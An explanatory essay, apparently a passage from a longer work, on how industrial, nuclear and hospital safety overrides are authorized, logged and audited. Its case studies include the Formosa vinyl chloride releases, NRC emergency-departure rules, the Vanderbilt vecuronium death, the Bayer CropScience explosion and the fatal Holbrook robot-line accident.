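Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, had its own release in June 2003, when a worker who was cleaning a reactor went to the one next to it, unbolted a cover and opened the drain valve, spilling about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. Both reactors had labels, and he could have heard the stirrer turning in the one he opened. A supervisor closed the valve from the control room, and the gas dispersed without igniting. Baton Rouge then locked its drain valves and gave only supervisors access to the keys. Managers at Illiopolis heard about the accident but did nothing, because Baton Rouge had no interlock on its valves and they considered the two operations too different. In both plants, though, a worker could go to the wrong reactor and open its valve.

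Formosa's Delaware City plant went further and in effect required two people to open a reactor's bottom valve. Each valve had a chain with two locks. The worker who cleaned the reactors held one key and the control-room operator held the other. In May 2005, more than a year after the explosion in Illinois, the operator gave the second key to a cleaning worker who had come to the control room. The worker then went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and transferred a running batch. About 2,500 pounds escaped.

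The operator had not broken a rule by handing over the key. Company policy required the exchange to happen in the control room so that somebody would always be watching the instruments. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the second person could never go to the valve. The second key was in effect an authorization, much like the spoken permission at Illiopolis but harder to skip.

| Arrangement | Who approves | Must that person be at the valve? | What stops a worker acting alone |
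|---|---|---|---|
| Illiopolis, 2004 | Shift supervisor | No | Nothing physical |
| Borden's 1992 proposal | Supervisor | Yes | A supervisor's key |
| Baton Rouge, after the 2003 release | Supervisor who controls the key | Only if the supervisor keeps hold of it | A locked valve |
| Delaware City, 2005 | Control-room operator | No, must stay in the control room | A second lock, until the key changes hands |

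A second person, like the aircraft's second sensor, helps only if they have a separate chance to notice the error. Once one worker carried both keys, a wrong turn could take effect without anyone else having a chance to catch it.

Delaware City could have caught the mistake with its operator still in the control room. The two keys opened a reactor that nobody was cleaning, so they evidently fitted more than one set of locks. If each reactor had had its own key, the operator would have handed over the key for the empty reactor, and it would not have opened the lock on the running one. Requiring the worker to read out the reactor's number by radio before the operator releases the lock would have a similar effect, though it relies more on both people paying attention.

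Software teams also use two-person rules, and an Amazon outage followed a change that had no second approval. The second person on a software team usually reviews a description of the change on a screen. This review has the same weakness as the Delaware City arrangement whenever the description does not match the actual system.

### The nuclear rule that names a person

US nuclear law also requires authorization, but it specifies the approver's qualifications and requires someone who has them to be nearby. Title 10, section 50.54(x) of the federal regulations lets a plant take "reasonable action" that departs from its license in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the license that would protect the public adequately or equally well. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator,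 at a minimum, must approve the departure before anyone acts.

Until the 1980s, regulations did not allow a nuclear plant to depart from its license under any circumstances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982) explained that companies were understandably reluctant to break their licenses even to protect the public. It gave the example of the Three Mile Island accident, when operators needed to shut off the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen gas to push water into the reactor, before the nitrogen reached the core. Nobody had foreseen this, and the plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to its license, prohibited it. The Commission also pointed to emergencies in which several failures happen together and the written procedures conflict.

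A review group set up after the accident had proposed that the most senior company official and the most senior NRC official available both approve the departure beforehand. The Commission rejected the requirement for NRC approval. It argued that requiring its staff's agreement would turn each departure into a license amendment, for which there was no time. The requirement would also shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, and the NRC employee on site might not be qualified to judge. The last two objections apply to many two-person rules, because a second signature can weaken the first signer's sense of responsibility and adds little if the second signer knows less.

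Commissioner Victor Gilinsky explained that a senior operator was chosen because, as he understood it, ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on both the basis and the importance of the technical specifications. Someone who sets a limit aside should know what it is for. The group leaders at Illiopolis knew what the interlock was for, and nobody replaced them.

A different paragraph of the regulations requires a senior operator to be in the control room, and another licensed person to be at the controls, whenever a reactor is operating. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Because a senior operator is already in the room, approval can take seconds, whereas the supervisor at Illiopolis might have been anywhere in the plant. The staffing rule probably matters as much as the approval rule, because people are more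 likely to skip an approval that is hard to get.

Someone approving an override from the control room still relies on instrument readings instead of seeing the equipment directly. Those readings can be wrong, as the valve light at Three Mile Island was. For most nuclear equipment this is a reasonable tradeoff, since sending someone to look could take too long or expose them to radiation.

The Commission expected plants to use this freedom rarely and promised to review each use afterward. It would penalize a company only if the action was unreasonable under the circumstances. In its 1982 proposal, the Commission acknowledged that it gave little guidance on which situations qualified and asked the public for comments. Under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant must now report any such departure from its technical specifications as soon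 as practical and within an hour. Review after the fact can discourage careless use, but it comes too late to stop a mistake that a second approver might have caught.

The phrase "as a minimum" later caused some confusion. An industry template for security plans required the emergency director, the plant's top official in a crisis, to get a senior operator's approval before departing from the license, and some people in the industry asked whether that matched the rule. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff answered in draft guidance, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that the template was acceptable but stricter than necessary. If someone above the senior operator is available, the decision passes to that person, who needs neither a senior operator's license nor a senior operator's agreement. The staff traced this reading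 to the Commission's 1983 explanation of the final rule.

That reading fits the usual chain of command, but it weakens Gilinsky's argument. A plant executive without a license may know less about the reason for a limit than the senior operator near the controls. The 2008 draft let each company require both people's agreement, which seems the better practice when both are available.

Newer rules tie approval less closely to presence. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* belong to Part 53, a separate set of rules for commercial reactors. They keep the emergency departure in almost the same words, but where the plant's design allows, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may approve it in place of a senior operator. These operators work at "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which, as the name suggests, should limit an accident without an operator's help. The eCFR's staffing rules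 for such plants require enough of these operators to monitor the reactors continually and to keep somebody responsible at all times, which leaves more room for an approver who is somewhere else. The eCFR's one-hour report also applies to Part 53 plants.

Section 50.54 also allows a plant to depart from its license conditions in a national security emergency, when this is immediately needed to meet objectives that the national command authority has set through the Commission. Paragraph (y) requires a senior operator's approval only for departures that protect public health and safety, and the national security paragraph names no approver at the plant. An override for national security can therefore be ordered by people far from the reactor.

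These nuclear rules grant legal permission but do not physically control the equipment. A priority module may still block a departure that a senior operator has approved, and a worker with a hose can bypass an interlock without authorization. A plant needs both a rule about who may decide and a device that makes the rule hard to ignore.

### Can the people affected order an override?

Everyone with authority in these cases worked for the company or the government. The neighbors in Illiopolis bore part of the risk but had no say. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a way to give residents a part in stopping automated controls in buildings, power grids and traffic signals.

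Residents would not operate the override themselves. Any resident could file a request, but others would decide:

- A duty engineer could pause the automation for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk to safety.
- A municipal controller could pause it for up to 72 hours if measurements of fairness, accessibility or service pass agreed limits.
- A civic board with community members could impose a hold of up to 30 days if the harm is serious, persistent or systemic.

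Each override may only switch the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested. For traffic signals, that means fixed timing with a walk signal in every cycle. The main difference from the air hose is that one worker could use the hose to put the valve in a position that was deadly under the conditions at the time. If the list of permitted actions is short and tested, a mistaken approval does less damage, so the city can safely give more people a say. Residents also know things that the controller may not measure, such as that a room full of old people is cold. They lack the knowledge to judge a reactor's pressure, and Mushkani does not propose that they should.

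To measure fairness in a power shortage, Mushkani compares how much of its demand each group loses:

$$D = \frac{\text{unserved energy}_p / \text{demand}_p}{\text{unserved energy}_o / \text{demand}_o}$$

Here $p$ stands for protected customers, who have medical or accessibility needs, and $o$ for all others. A value of 1 means both groups lose the same share. The suggested limit is 1.2.

Mushkani tested the idea only in simulations with synthetic data. In a simulated day of power shortage, the override cut the ratio from 5.61 to 0.69, while the total shortfall stayed at 76.51 megawatt-hours. In a community center, it spared older visitors two hours of cold and raised the building's energy use by 77 kilowatt-hours, or about 1 percent. On a grid of 16 intersections, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds.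 Buses also ran at more even intervals.

The power result looks less one-sided in megawatt-hours. Protected customers' unserved energy fell from 49.72 to 14.22 megawatt-hours, but everyone else's more than doubled, from 26.78 to 62.29. The figures imply that the other customers used about three times as much electricity, so sharing the shortage in proportion to use would have left the protected group about 19 megawatt-hours short. The override therefore gave them more than an equal share of the power. That may well be right for people who depend on medical equipment, but it is a political choice, and the fairness limit protects only one of the two groups. Mushkani also gave the original controller a cost formula that disadvantaged protected customers, so a real grid with a milder bias would gain less from the override.

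More importantly, the simulations do not test the new part of the proposal. The written policy requires the municipal controller or the civic board to decide on longer holds, but the published algorithm applies the fallback as soon as a measurement passes its limit. In the power and traffic cases the software triggered the override, and in the community center the staff did so by reporting that people were present. No simulated resident filed a request and no board voted. The results show that the fallbacks help the intended groups, but not whether residents and boards would use the power well, or in time, since a day-long power shortage could be over before a board meets.

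Mushkani consulted city staff and community organizations about the measurements, limits and fallbacks, and rehearsed the escalation steps with them, but these groups did not endorse any particular number. Mushkani acknowledges the danger of "strategic overrides" but offers no remedy. For instance, a neighborhood could request repeated holds to keep through traffic off its streets, and the proposal sets no limit on them.

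The proposal also does not rank the three levels against each other. Suppose a board has put the traffic signals on fixed timing for 30 days, and on the tenth day a flood closes a bridge and the duty engineer wants the adaptive controller back to clear the jam. The engineer has authority to pause the automation for safety, but the proposal gives no one explicit authority to restart it during a hold. A city that adopted the scheme would have to decide in advance whose order takes priority, much as a nuclear plant has to decide whether an "open" or "close" command takes priority at the feedwater valve.

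## How can overrides be logged and audited?

A rule about who may order an override is hard to enforce if nobody can tell afterward that one took place. At Illiopolis, a worker could use the emergency air hose and hang it back up without leaving a trace. Hospital medicine cabinets, by contrast, record every override automatically.

An automated dispensing cabinet is a set of computer-controlled locked drawers that holds drugs on a hospital ward. Most hospitals use these cabinets as their main way of distributing drugs, according to *Guidelines for the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Cabinets* from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit. Normally a doctor enters an order, a pharmacist reviews it for problems such as a wrong dose or an allergy, and the nurse then withdraws the drug listed under the patient's name. An override lets the nurse choose from a longer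 list and take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Hospitals allow overrides because a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for this review.

### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

On December 26, 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was waiting for a full-body scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something for her anxiety, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, later inspected the hospital, and its *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) gives the times from the medication cabinet's log. The order went in at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49. At 2:59, a nurse used the cabinet's override to withdraw vecuronium, which nobody had ordered. Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles, including those a person needs to breathe.

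The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, had typed "VE" into the cabinet's search box. Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets* explains that she did not realize the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name. When Versed did not appear, she triggered the override, typed "VE" again and got vecuronium. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. She told the CMS inspectors that she chose the first drug on the list and read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial, but did not check the name again. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralyzing agent.

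Vaught injected the drug and left. At 3:29 staff called an emergency team to the scanner, and the team restored the patient's pulse. Another nurse later noticed the vial and asked whether the patient had received that drug. Vaught told the doctors at once that it was her mistake. The patient died the next day.

The pharmacist finished the two-minute review ten minutes before the withdrawal, so the override saved no time. It did remove the link between the approved order and the drug taken from the drawer. The approval was for Versed, just as a supervisor's approval at Illiopolis would have been for the empty reactor. Scanning a bar code at the bedside could have restored that link, but the hospital had not yet introduced scanning in radiology.

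The cabinet recorded the withdrawal, but nobody entered the drug in the patient's chart. A hospital official told the inspectors that everyone had been busy with the resuscitation and that Vaught had no chance to chart it. The inspection came ten months after the death, and only because someone had complained. CMS faulted the hospital for failing to analyze the error thoroughly and announced that it would end the hospital's participation in Medicare. It withdrew the threat in its *Retraction of Termination Notice* (2018), after the hospital had submitted a plan of correction.

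In March 2022 a Nashville jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge gave her three years' probation. She never denied the mistake but disputed that the override was unusual. She had told the state nursing board that nurses overrode the cabinets every day, partly because new records software was causing delays. By her account, this patient's care alone required at least 20 overrides in three days. A Vanderbilt official testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical problems some weeks before the death.

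### How many overrides are too many?

A cabinet log can help settle a disagreement like that one because it records all the other overrides too. ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors* pointed out that the inspectors did not discuss how many overrides nurses made each day to keep up with their work. If nurses routinely used the override to get ordinary drugs, Vaught's decision to use it looks less like recklessness and more like local practice, though her failure to read the label looks the same either way.

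A hospital that counts its overrides would still have trouble judging whether the number is too high. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, a study of a Saudi hospital by Said, Joosub and colleagues, notes that there is no national standard for an acceptable override rate. A single standard would probably mislead anyway, because an emergency department that overrides often may be using the function as intended, while a quiet ward with a tenth as many overrides may be using it mostly to avoid waiting. The share of overrides that were not urgent is more useful, but a hospital can work it out only if it knows the reason for each override.

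Non-urgent overrides seem to be common. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a 2025 review, found many studies that described unnecessarily frequent overrides as a problem. The reported causes are queues at the dispensing cabinet, too little training, and confusion about which overrides the hospital permits. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write their orders promptly, since a nurse cannot wait for an order to be reviewed if it has not been written.

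AHRQ PSNet's *Assessing and monitoring override medications in automated dispensing devices* (2017) summarizes a 2006 study in which Kowiatek and colleagues counted which drugs hospital staff took on override and how often, had an expert panel revise the list of permitted drugs, and built a tool for monitoring overrides. They also measured how opioid overrides changed. Counting before and after matters because otherwise a hospital that shortens its list cannot tell whether overrides fell or staff moved to another workaround, such as borrowing a drug withdrawn for a different patient.

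### Who may override, and for which drugs?

Under ISMP's best practices for hospitals, staff should have an order before withdrawing a drug, even on override, though a spoken order is enough. An override is meant to skip the pharmacist but not the doctor. The CMS inspectors quoted an ISMP vice president as saying that staff sometimes override without an order because they expect one to come.

In its checklist *Reducing Risks Associated With Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, the insurer MedPro asks whether people from several professions decide together which drugs are available on override and who may take them, and whether the hospital limits overrides to cases where waiting for the pharmacist could harm the patient. *Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety*, which draws on ISMP's guidance, recommends that a committee approve the override policy and that staff routinely review reports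 of overrides to find and remove whatever keeps pharmacists from reviewing orders in time. For emergency departments, Weant recommends in *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk* that prescribers, nurses and pharmacists regularly recheck the list of drugs available on override and the drugs that staff override most.

ISMP's Canadian counterpart went further, recommending in *Safe Medication Practices* (2007) that hospitals restrict or eliminate the "critical override" except when the computer system is down. That is reasonable where a pharmacist is always available and responds in two minutes, as at Vanderbilt that afternoon. A small hospital with no pharmacist at night would need another arrangement for emergencies.

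On March 1, 2018, Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list but kept rocuronium, a similar paralyzing drug, because a working group judged that lacking it in an emergency was a greater risk to patients than leaving it on the list. Doctors use such drugs when they have to put a breathing tube into a patient quickly. Later that year, the hospital labeled all four of its paralyzing drugs "PARALYZING AGENT" in the cabinet. A nurse now has to type "PARA" to reach them, so a search for a sedative should no longer bring one up.

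Taking vecuronium off the override list does not fix the search that led to the mix-up. Hospital Pharmacist's Letter's *Minimize Med Errors With Safe ADC Use* reports a later case in which someone meant to give Versed to an agitated COVID-19 patient and took verapamil, a heart drug, on override. Versed, vecuronium and verapamil all begin with "ve", which probably explains both mistakes. ISMP has recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name, and "verse" matches neither of the wrong drugs. Becker's Hospital Review reports that ISMP also wants clinicians to select the condition they are treating before they take a high-alert drug, one that is especially dangerous in a mix-up. That selection becomes a check if the cabinet refuses to release a paralyzing drug for anxiety.

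### How an emergency path becomes routine

Chemical plants have the same problem with interlocks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), describes an explosion on August 28, 2008, at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Staff were restarting a unit after a long shutdown in which the company had replaced the control system and a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater. When pressure in the vessel began to climb, the control room sent two employees to find out why, and they were close by when it exploded. One died from injuries at the scene and the other 41 days later. The authorities advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors for over three hours.

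The vessel broke down waste that contained methomyl, an insecticide. The operators had overridden an interlock that, according to *CSB report on Bayer CropScience* (2011), was supposed to keep the waste out until they had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it to a minimum temperature. Methomyl breaks down as it enters hot solvent, but in cool solvent it accumulates until it reacts all at once.

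John Bresland, then chairman of the CSB, told a House subcommittee that the vessel's heating system was too small and that Bayer's managers had known this for a long time. To cope with the heater, operators had to depart from the written procedure and bypass safeguards. Other causes included poor training on the new control system, misaligned valves and a weak safety review before the restart. The bypass had become part of how the unit started up rather than a response to an emergency.

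Emergency overrides become routine in similar ways in the hospital and the plant. The normal route is slow or broken because of a queue, a search that cannot find a brand name or a heater that cannot reach its temperature. Somebody uses the emergency route and nothing bad happens. Colleagues copy it, and new staff learn it as the way to do the job. The warning appears on the screen every time, so people stop reading it. The workaround also reduces the trouble caused by the original fault, so managers have less reason to pay for a repair.

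Individual experience does little to correct this. If one override in 100 goes wrong, a nurse who has made 50 of them has about a 60 percent chance of never having seen a mistake. Only someone who looks at everyone's overrides together can see the risk, which is the main argument for keeping a log.

Bayer's managers already knew about the heater defect, but they could have learned from a log how often operators were bypassing the interlock because of it. A count that grows with every startup may be harder to ignore than a known defect.

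### What IEC 61511 asks of a bypass

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems, the separate equipment for emergency shutdowns. The second edition came out in 2016 with an amendment in 2017, according to a companion document, IEC's *Functional safety* (2020). Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes the clauses that apply when someone bypasses part of such a system:

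- **Authorization.** Every bypass needs approval, and a key lock or password protects the means of activating it.
- **Time limit.** The operator must know the longest time the bypass may last.
- **Indication.** Operators must be able to see that a bypass is active, and it may not disable alarms or manual shutdown.
- **Record.** A bypass log must show the status of every bypass.
- **Restoration.** Written procedures must describe how staff clear the bypass afterward.

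The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures, which the standard calls compensating measures, reduce the risk enough. These can be a second instrument that does the same job or, if there is none, a person. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long served on a committee that works on the standard, says that this person needs to know which reading to watch, at what value to act and what to do. It is harder to establish whether a person can do all that in the time the process allows. At Bayer, somebody would have had to notice that the waste was accumulating and stop the flow before the reaction ran away.

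The time limit is based on how long protection may be missing. A shutdown system that must work at least 99 times out of 100 when the plant needs it can be unavailable for about 88 hours a year, which is 1 percent of 8,760. A common allowance for one repair is 72 hours, which Marszal traces to a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and waits for Monday's day shift. One such repair uses more than four-fifths of the 88 hours, not counting hidden failures. A device that is bypassed all year provides no automatic protection, however good its design.

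The standard does not specify what should happen if the limit passes before the repair is finished. A timer could end the bypass automatically, but that may shut the plant down if the sensor is still broken. Kenexis notes that automatic timers can make an engineer deeply unpopular, but still prefers logic that restores protection by itself to relying on operators to remember their bypasses. For repairs, an alarm at the limit and a new approval for any extension seem a sensible compromise. Automatic restoration is easier to justify for a bypass needed only for startup, because the controller can measure the condition that ends it, such as a normal operating temperature.

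The Bayer unit used methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. According to *CSB report on Bayer CropScience*, the unit's monitors for the gas were not working during the restart, but the company's emergency staff assumed they were. A display that shows both the control room and emergency staff which protections are off would address this problem.

Engineers can also get around a safety system by forcing, which means telling the controller to ignore an instrument and use a fixed value. If they force a tank's level reading to 50 percent, the controller keeps using that value even if the tank overflows. The standard allows forcing while the system stays in service only under written procedures and restricted access, and it requires an announcement or an alarm. Forcing therefore belongs in the bypass log too, even though engineers do it from a computer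 rather than a switch.

### What should a record contain?

An entry has to let a stranger reconstruct what happened. The table lists the fields this requires and fills them in for Vanderbilt.

| Field | What a full entry would have held at Vanderbilt |
|---|---|
| Who or what sent the command | The nurse, under her own login |
| The command and its target | Withdraw vecuronium, 10 mg, for this patient |
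| Reason | Anxiety before a scan |
| Check skipped | Pharmacist's review of vecuronium |
| Start and end | Withdrawal at 2:59 p.m., time of injection unknown |
| Result | Emergency call at 3:29 p.m. |
| Reviewer | Someone other than the nurse, with a date |

The cabinet recorded who sent the command, which drug was withdrawn and when. The rest had to come from interviews, and nobody ever established the time of the injection. Logging the reason beside the command would make the mistake obvious, because no one treats anxiety with vecuronium, a paralyzing drug. Either field alone would look normal, since hospitals treat anxious patients and use vecuronium every day.

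The log field for the skipped check matters most for routine overrides. If the same check appears in 90 entries a month, either the check is too slow or the rule requiring it is too broad. At Bayer, the entry would have been "minimum solvent temperature" at startup after startup.

Times from different systems need to be compared carefully. The Versed order lists a time of 3:00 p.m., but the cabinet's log shows the order arriving at 2:47. The later time is probably when the dose was due. A reviewer who had only the order would conclude that the nurse went to the cabinet a minute before the doctor ordered the drug.

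### Why the sender should not keep the log

At Vanderbilt, the people handling the emergency had no time to fill in the chart, but the cabinet kept its log automatically. Lack of time is the most ordinary reason to have the equipment that receives a command write the entry. Senders may also be mistaken or dishonest. A worker who has gone to the wrong reactor will write down the one he believes he is at, and someone who has knowingly broken a rule may write nothing.

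A program that sends an override can record "valve closed" merely because it sent the command to close, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that the command had been sent. The log should therefore record the command as the equipment received it and, separately, what an independent sensor measured afterward.

If the account that sends overrides can also delete log entries or switch off logging, the log is only as trustworthy as that account. Common protections are to let senders add entries but never edit them, to keep a copy on a machine that a different team manages, and to number the entries so that a missing one leaves a gap. A program that runs under a manager's login will appear in the log as the manager, so any automated sender, including an AI system, needs its own identity. In some fields, the law requires companies to keep such logs.

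None of this helps if the override never passes through a device that can record it, as with the hose at Illiopolis. A cheap remedy is a numbered seal that a worker has to break to use the hose. Anyone walking past can then see that somebody has used it, but not who or why.

### Auditing 400 overrides

Somebody has to read the log. Suppose a hospital has 400 overrides a month and 1 percent of them, or four, are wrong. A pharmacist picks 20 at random and reviews them carefully. Each has a 99 percent chance of being fine, so the chance that the sample contains at least one of the wrong ones is about

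$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

In about four months out of five, the pharmacist will find nothing wrong. Three clean months in a row are slightly more likely than not, and a manager could easily read them as proof that there is no problem. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the four, the pharmacist would have to review about 210 overrides, more than half of the total.

Reviewing all 400 overrides each month would find about four mistakes, provided that the reviewer recognizes each one. At three minutes per override, that would take 20 hours a month instead of one. The smaller sample can still be used to estimate the error rate over a longer period. After a year, the pharmacist will have checked 240 overrides and found two or three mistakes, which suggests a rate of roughly 1 percent. But about 45 other mistakes will have gone unnoticed, and any of them could have led to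 a death or near miss that the hospital could have learned from.

Vanderbilt's plan of correction included a random audit. For three months, its chief nursing officers were to oversee weekly reviews of five patients' charts from each unit, mainly to check whether staff had recorded monitoring and handovers properly. The audit was a fair test of whether nurses followed the new rules, but even with a much larger sample it would have been a poor way to find the original error, because the patient's chart did not mention vecuronium.

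Comparing the override log with the doctors' orders works better than sampling either one. A program can check every override and flag any drug that nobody ordered for that patient. At Vanderbilt it would have found vecuronium without an order and, a little later, an order for Versed that nobody had filled. Suppose the program flags 40 of the 400 overrides, including three of the four mistakes. Reviewing those 40 takes two hours and finds 75% of the mistakes, while a random sample of 20 overrides would find 5% on average. A small random sample of the remaining 360 could then show whether the program is missing a whole class of mistakes, such as the right drug in the wrong dose.

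A program can make this comparison within seconds of the withdrawal, far sooner than a monthly review. At Vanderbilt, half an hour passed between the withdrawal and the emergency call. A message at 2:59 telling a pharmacist that someone had just taken a paralyzing drug without an order might have arrived before the injection. But pharmacists would also receive many false alarms, because in real emergencies the order is often spoken and not yet entered. Limiting the messages to the few drugs that can kill within minutes would keep the number of false alarms manageable.

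## Can software keep a machine still while someone inspects it?

A log can show that a machine started during an inspection, but only after the inspector has been hurt. Preventing the start requires an inspection hold, and for most maintenance work US law requires a mechanical one. That requirement comes from the lockout/tagout rule (29 CFR 1910.147), which the workplace-safety regulator OSHA issued in 1989. The rule covers servicing and maintenance in which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. OSHA now wants to let computer-based controls hold machines still in some cases.

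### How a lockout works

Before servicing a machine, a worker shuts it down in the usual way, then uses an energy-isolating device to cut off its energy. OSHA defines this as a mechanical device that physically blocks energy, such as a disconnect switch, a valve in a pipe, or a solid block under a raised part. The worker locks the device in the safe position with a personal padlock and releases any energy left in the machine, for instance by bleeding a pressurized line. Finally, the worker tries to start the machine to confirm that it is de-energized.

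A worker who locks a machine keeps the key. According to the trade magazine ISHN, employers must have a policy that only the employee who applied a lock may remove it. The rule makes an exception when that employee has left the site, but the employer must first check that they have gone. When several people work on one machine, each adds a lock, so nobody can start it until the last person has finished. A warning tag may replace the lock only if the employer's tag program protects workers equally well.

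The rule also exempts small adjustments during normal production if other measures protect the worker. J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* explains that the rule generally applies once employees have to remove or bypass a guard, or put any part of their body where the machine does its work.

A lockout works like the second design for the imaginary cooling pump, so it blocks emergency starts too. But the inspector does not need to know who might send a command or what rank it would have.

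### Why a stop button does not count

OSHA's definition of an energy-isolating device excludes push buttons, selector switches and other parts of a control circuit. So, as J. J. Keller points out, turning a machine off at its power switch or pressing the emergency stop is not a lockout.

A large motor gets its power through a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The start and stop buttons are on a separate low-power circuit that feeds the electromagnet. Pressing "stop" releases the magnet, which opens the contactor and cuts power to the motor. But the supply is still live as far as the contactor, which can be closed again by a wiring fault or by anything else on the control circuit, such as a timer, a level sensor or an operator in another city. An open disconnect switch cuts the supply upstream of the contactor, so the motor has no electricity to run on even if a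 start command closes the contactor.

The control-board switch at the Texas pump station was a selector switch, so turning it to "off" would not have met the rule. The alarm panel in Idaho was also a control, and disabling it did not prevent the gas release.

Many motors also have a local-control switch, which determines whether they respond to the buttons beside the machine or to commands from elsewhere. In an October 2026 trial by the consulting firm Booz Allen, a motor's local-control setting blocked a remote start. How far an inspector can rely on the setting depends on the wiring. If the switch physically breaks the wire that carries remote commands, no remote program can restore the connection. If the switch only sends its position to a controller, which then blocks remote commands, the protection depends on software, and the US nuclear regulator does not accept that kind of disconnection.

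| What the inspector has done | Effect of a remote start command |
|---|---|
| Pressed an ordinary stop button | The motor may run |
| Set a local-control switch that breaks the remote wire | Blocked, unless another start signal joins the circuit after the switch |
| Set a local-control switch that a program reads | Blocked as long as the program works as intended |
| Opened and padlocked the disconnect switch | No power reaches the motor |

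A local-control switch usually has no personal lock, so a colleague who does not know about the inspection can switch it back to remote. The buttons beside the machine also still work in local control. The switch is useful as a second barrier but is a poor replacement for the padlock.

### The robot line in Ionia

On July 7, 2015, Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died inside a robot line at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. Her husband sued, and *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, describes the accident in detail. Both sides accepted much of that account.

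The line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. During production the walls were partly lowered so robots could pass parts across. A robot from zone 130 placed parts in two fixtures in zone 140, the robots there welded them, and a robot from zone 150 lifted out the finished hitch to cool.

To enter a zone, a technician pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls so that robots in neighboring zones could not reach in. The other zones kept running. The technician then put a tagged lock on the open door to keep it from closing, because the zone's robots would not run automatically while the door was open. The plant called this lockout, but as the court describes it, the lock secured only the door, and the plant relied on the controller to keep the robots still.

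That day a hitch sat crooked in its fixture, and the robot from zone 150 could not lift it. The robot stopped with its arm stretched over the lowered wall into zone 140. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door, which shut that zone down. To free the arm, she had to go into zone 140 with the robot's pendant, a control panel on a cable. She was supposed to leave zone 150, walk to the door of zone 140 and press the button there. For reasons nobody knows, she climbed over the wall instead.

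| Zone | Job of its robots | When she entered zone 150 by the door | When she climbed into zone 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Place parts in zone 140 | Kept running | Could still reach into zone 140 |
| 140 | Weld the parts | Kept running | Still had power |
| 150 | Lift out finished hitches | Stopped | Moved under her manual control |

The wall between zones 140 and 150 should have risen when zone 150 shut down, but the stuck arm she had come to fix blocked it, leaving a gap she could climb through. The wall on the far side of zone 140 stayed down because nobody had pressed the button for that zone.

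The robots in zone 130 delivered a new part only when sensors showed an empty fixture. The sensors could register a hitch as missing if it had moved by four millimeters. After Holbrook moved the arm, the sensors apparently signaled that a fixture was empty. A robot from zone 130 swung in with another hitch, crushed her head and pinned her against the one already there. The welding robots then began to weld the new part.

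Nobody had sent an emergency command. As at the Texas pump, the controller carried out a routine step with no input showing that a person was in the way. Within hours, the line had a new program that shut down at least these three zones whenever anyone opened a door to one of them. With that program, the robot in zone 130 would have stopped as soon as Holbrook opened the first door, and she would probably have survived climbing the wall.

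A padlock on the power supply of the whole line would also have saved her, but it would have cut the power she needed to move the stuck arm. The lockout rule lets workers briefly restore power to position a machine, but only after they have cleared everyone from the area, so it does not suit a technician who has to stand near the arm and steer it. She needed one live robot under her control and the power to its neighbors locked off, which is possible only if the neighbors have their own supply switch.

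The usual test at the end of a lockout could also have misled her. If she had tried to start zone 150, nothing would have moved, and she might have concluded that she was safe. But the robot that killed her was waiting for a sensor signal, and pressing a start button in zone 150 would not have shown that.

### Who answers for the program?

Prodomax, a Canadian company, had designed and built the line. Holbrook's husband argued that its controller should have stopped every zone from the beginning and that programming it otherwise was negligent. The court held that the program was a product, or at least part of the design of one. Under Michigan law the husband could therefore sue over it only through a product-liability claim, which has capped damages. The court dismissed the claims against Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line, partly because both sides agreed that it was neither the manufacturer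 nor a seller.

Prodomax replied that Holbrook had misused the line. In Michigan that is a defense only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse, and the court found that Prodomax had foreseen it. The company's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to keep people from crossing between zones. On the zone 150 side, the top of the lowered wall was only 37 inches above the raised platform where a technician would stand. The court let the claims against Prodomax go ahead without deciding whether the design was defective, and it allowed that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

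A hold that works only for people who use the door is incomplete if designers expect people to climb the wall. A floor scanner or pressure mat in zone 140 could have detected Holbrook however she got in. Either would still be a control circuit, which OSHA would not accept in place of a lockout, but it would have protected against the mistake she made.

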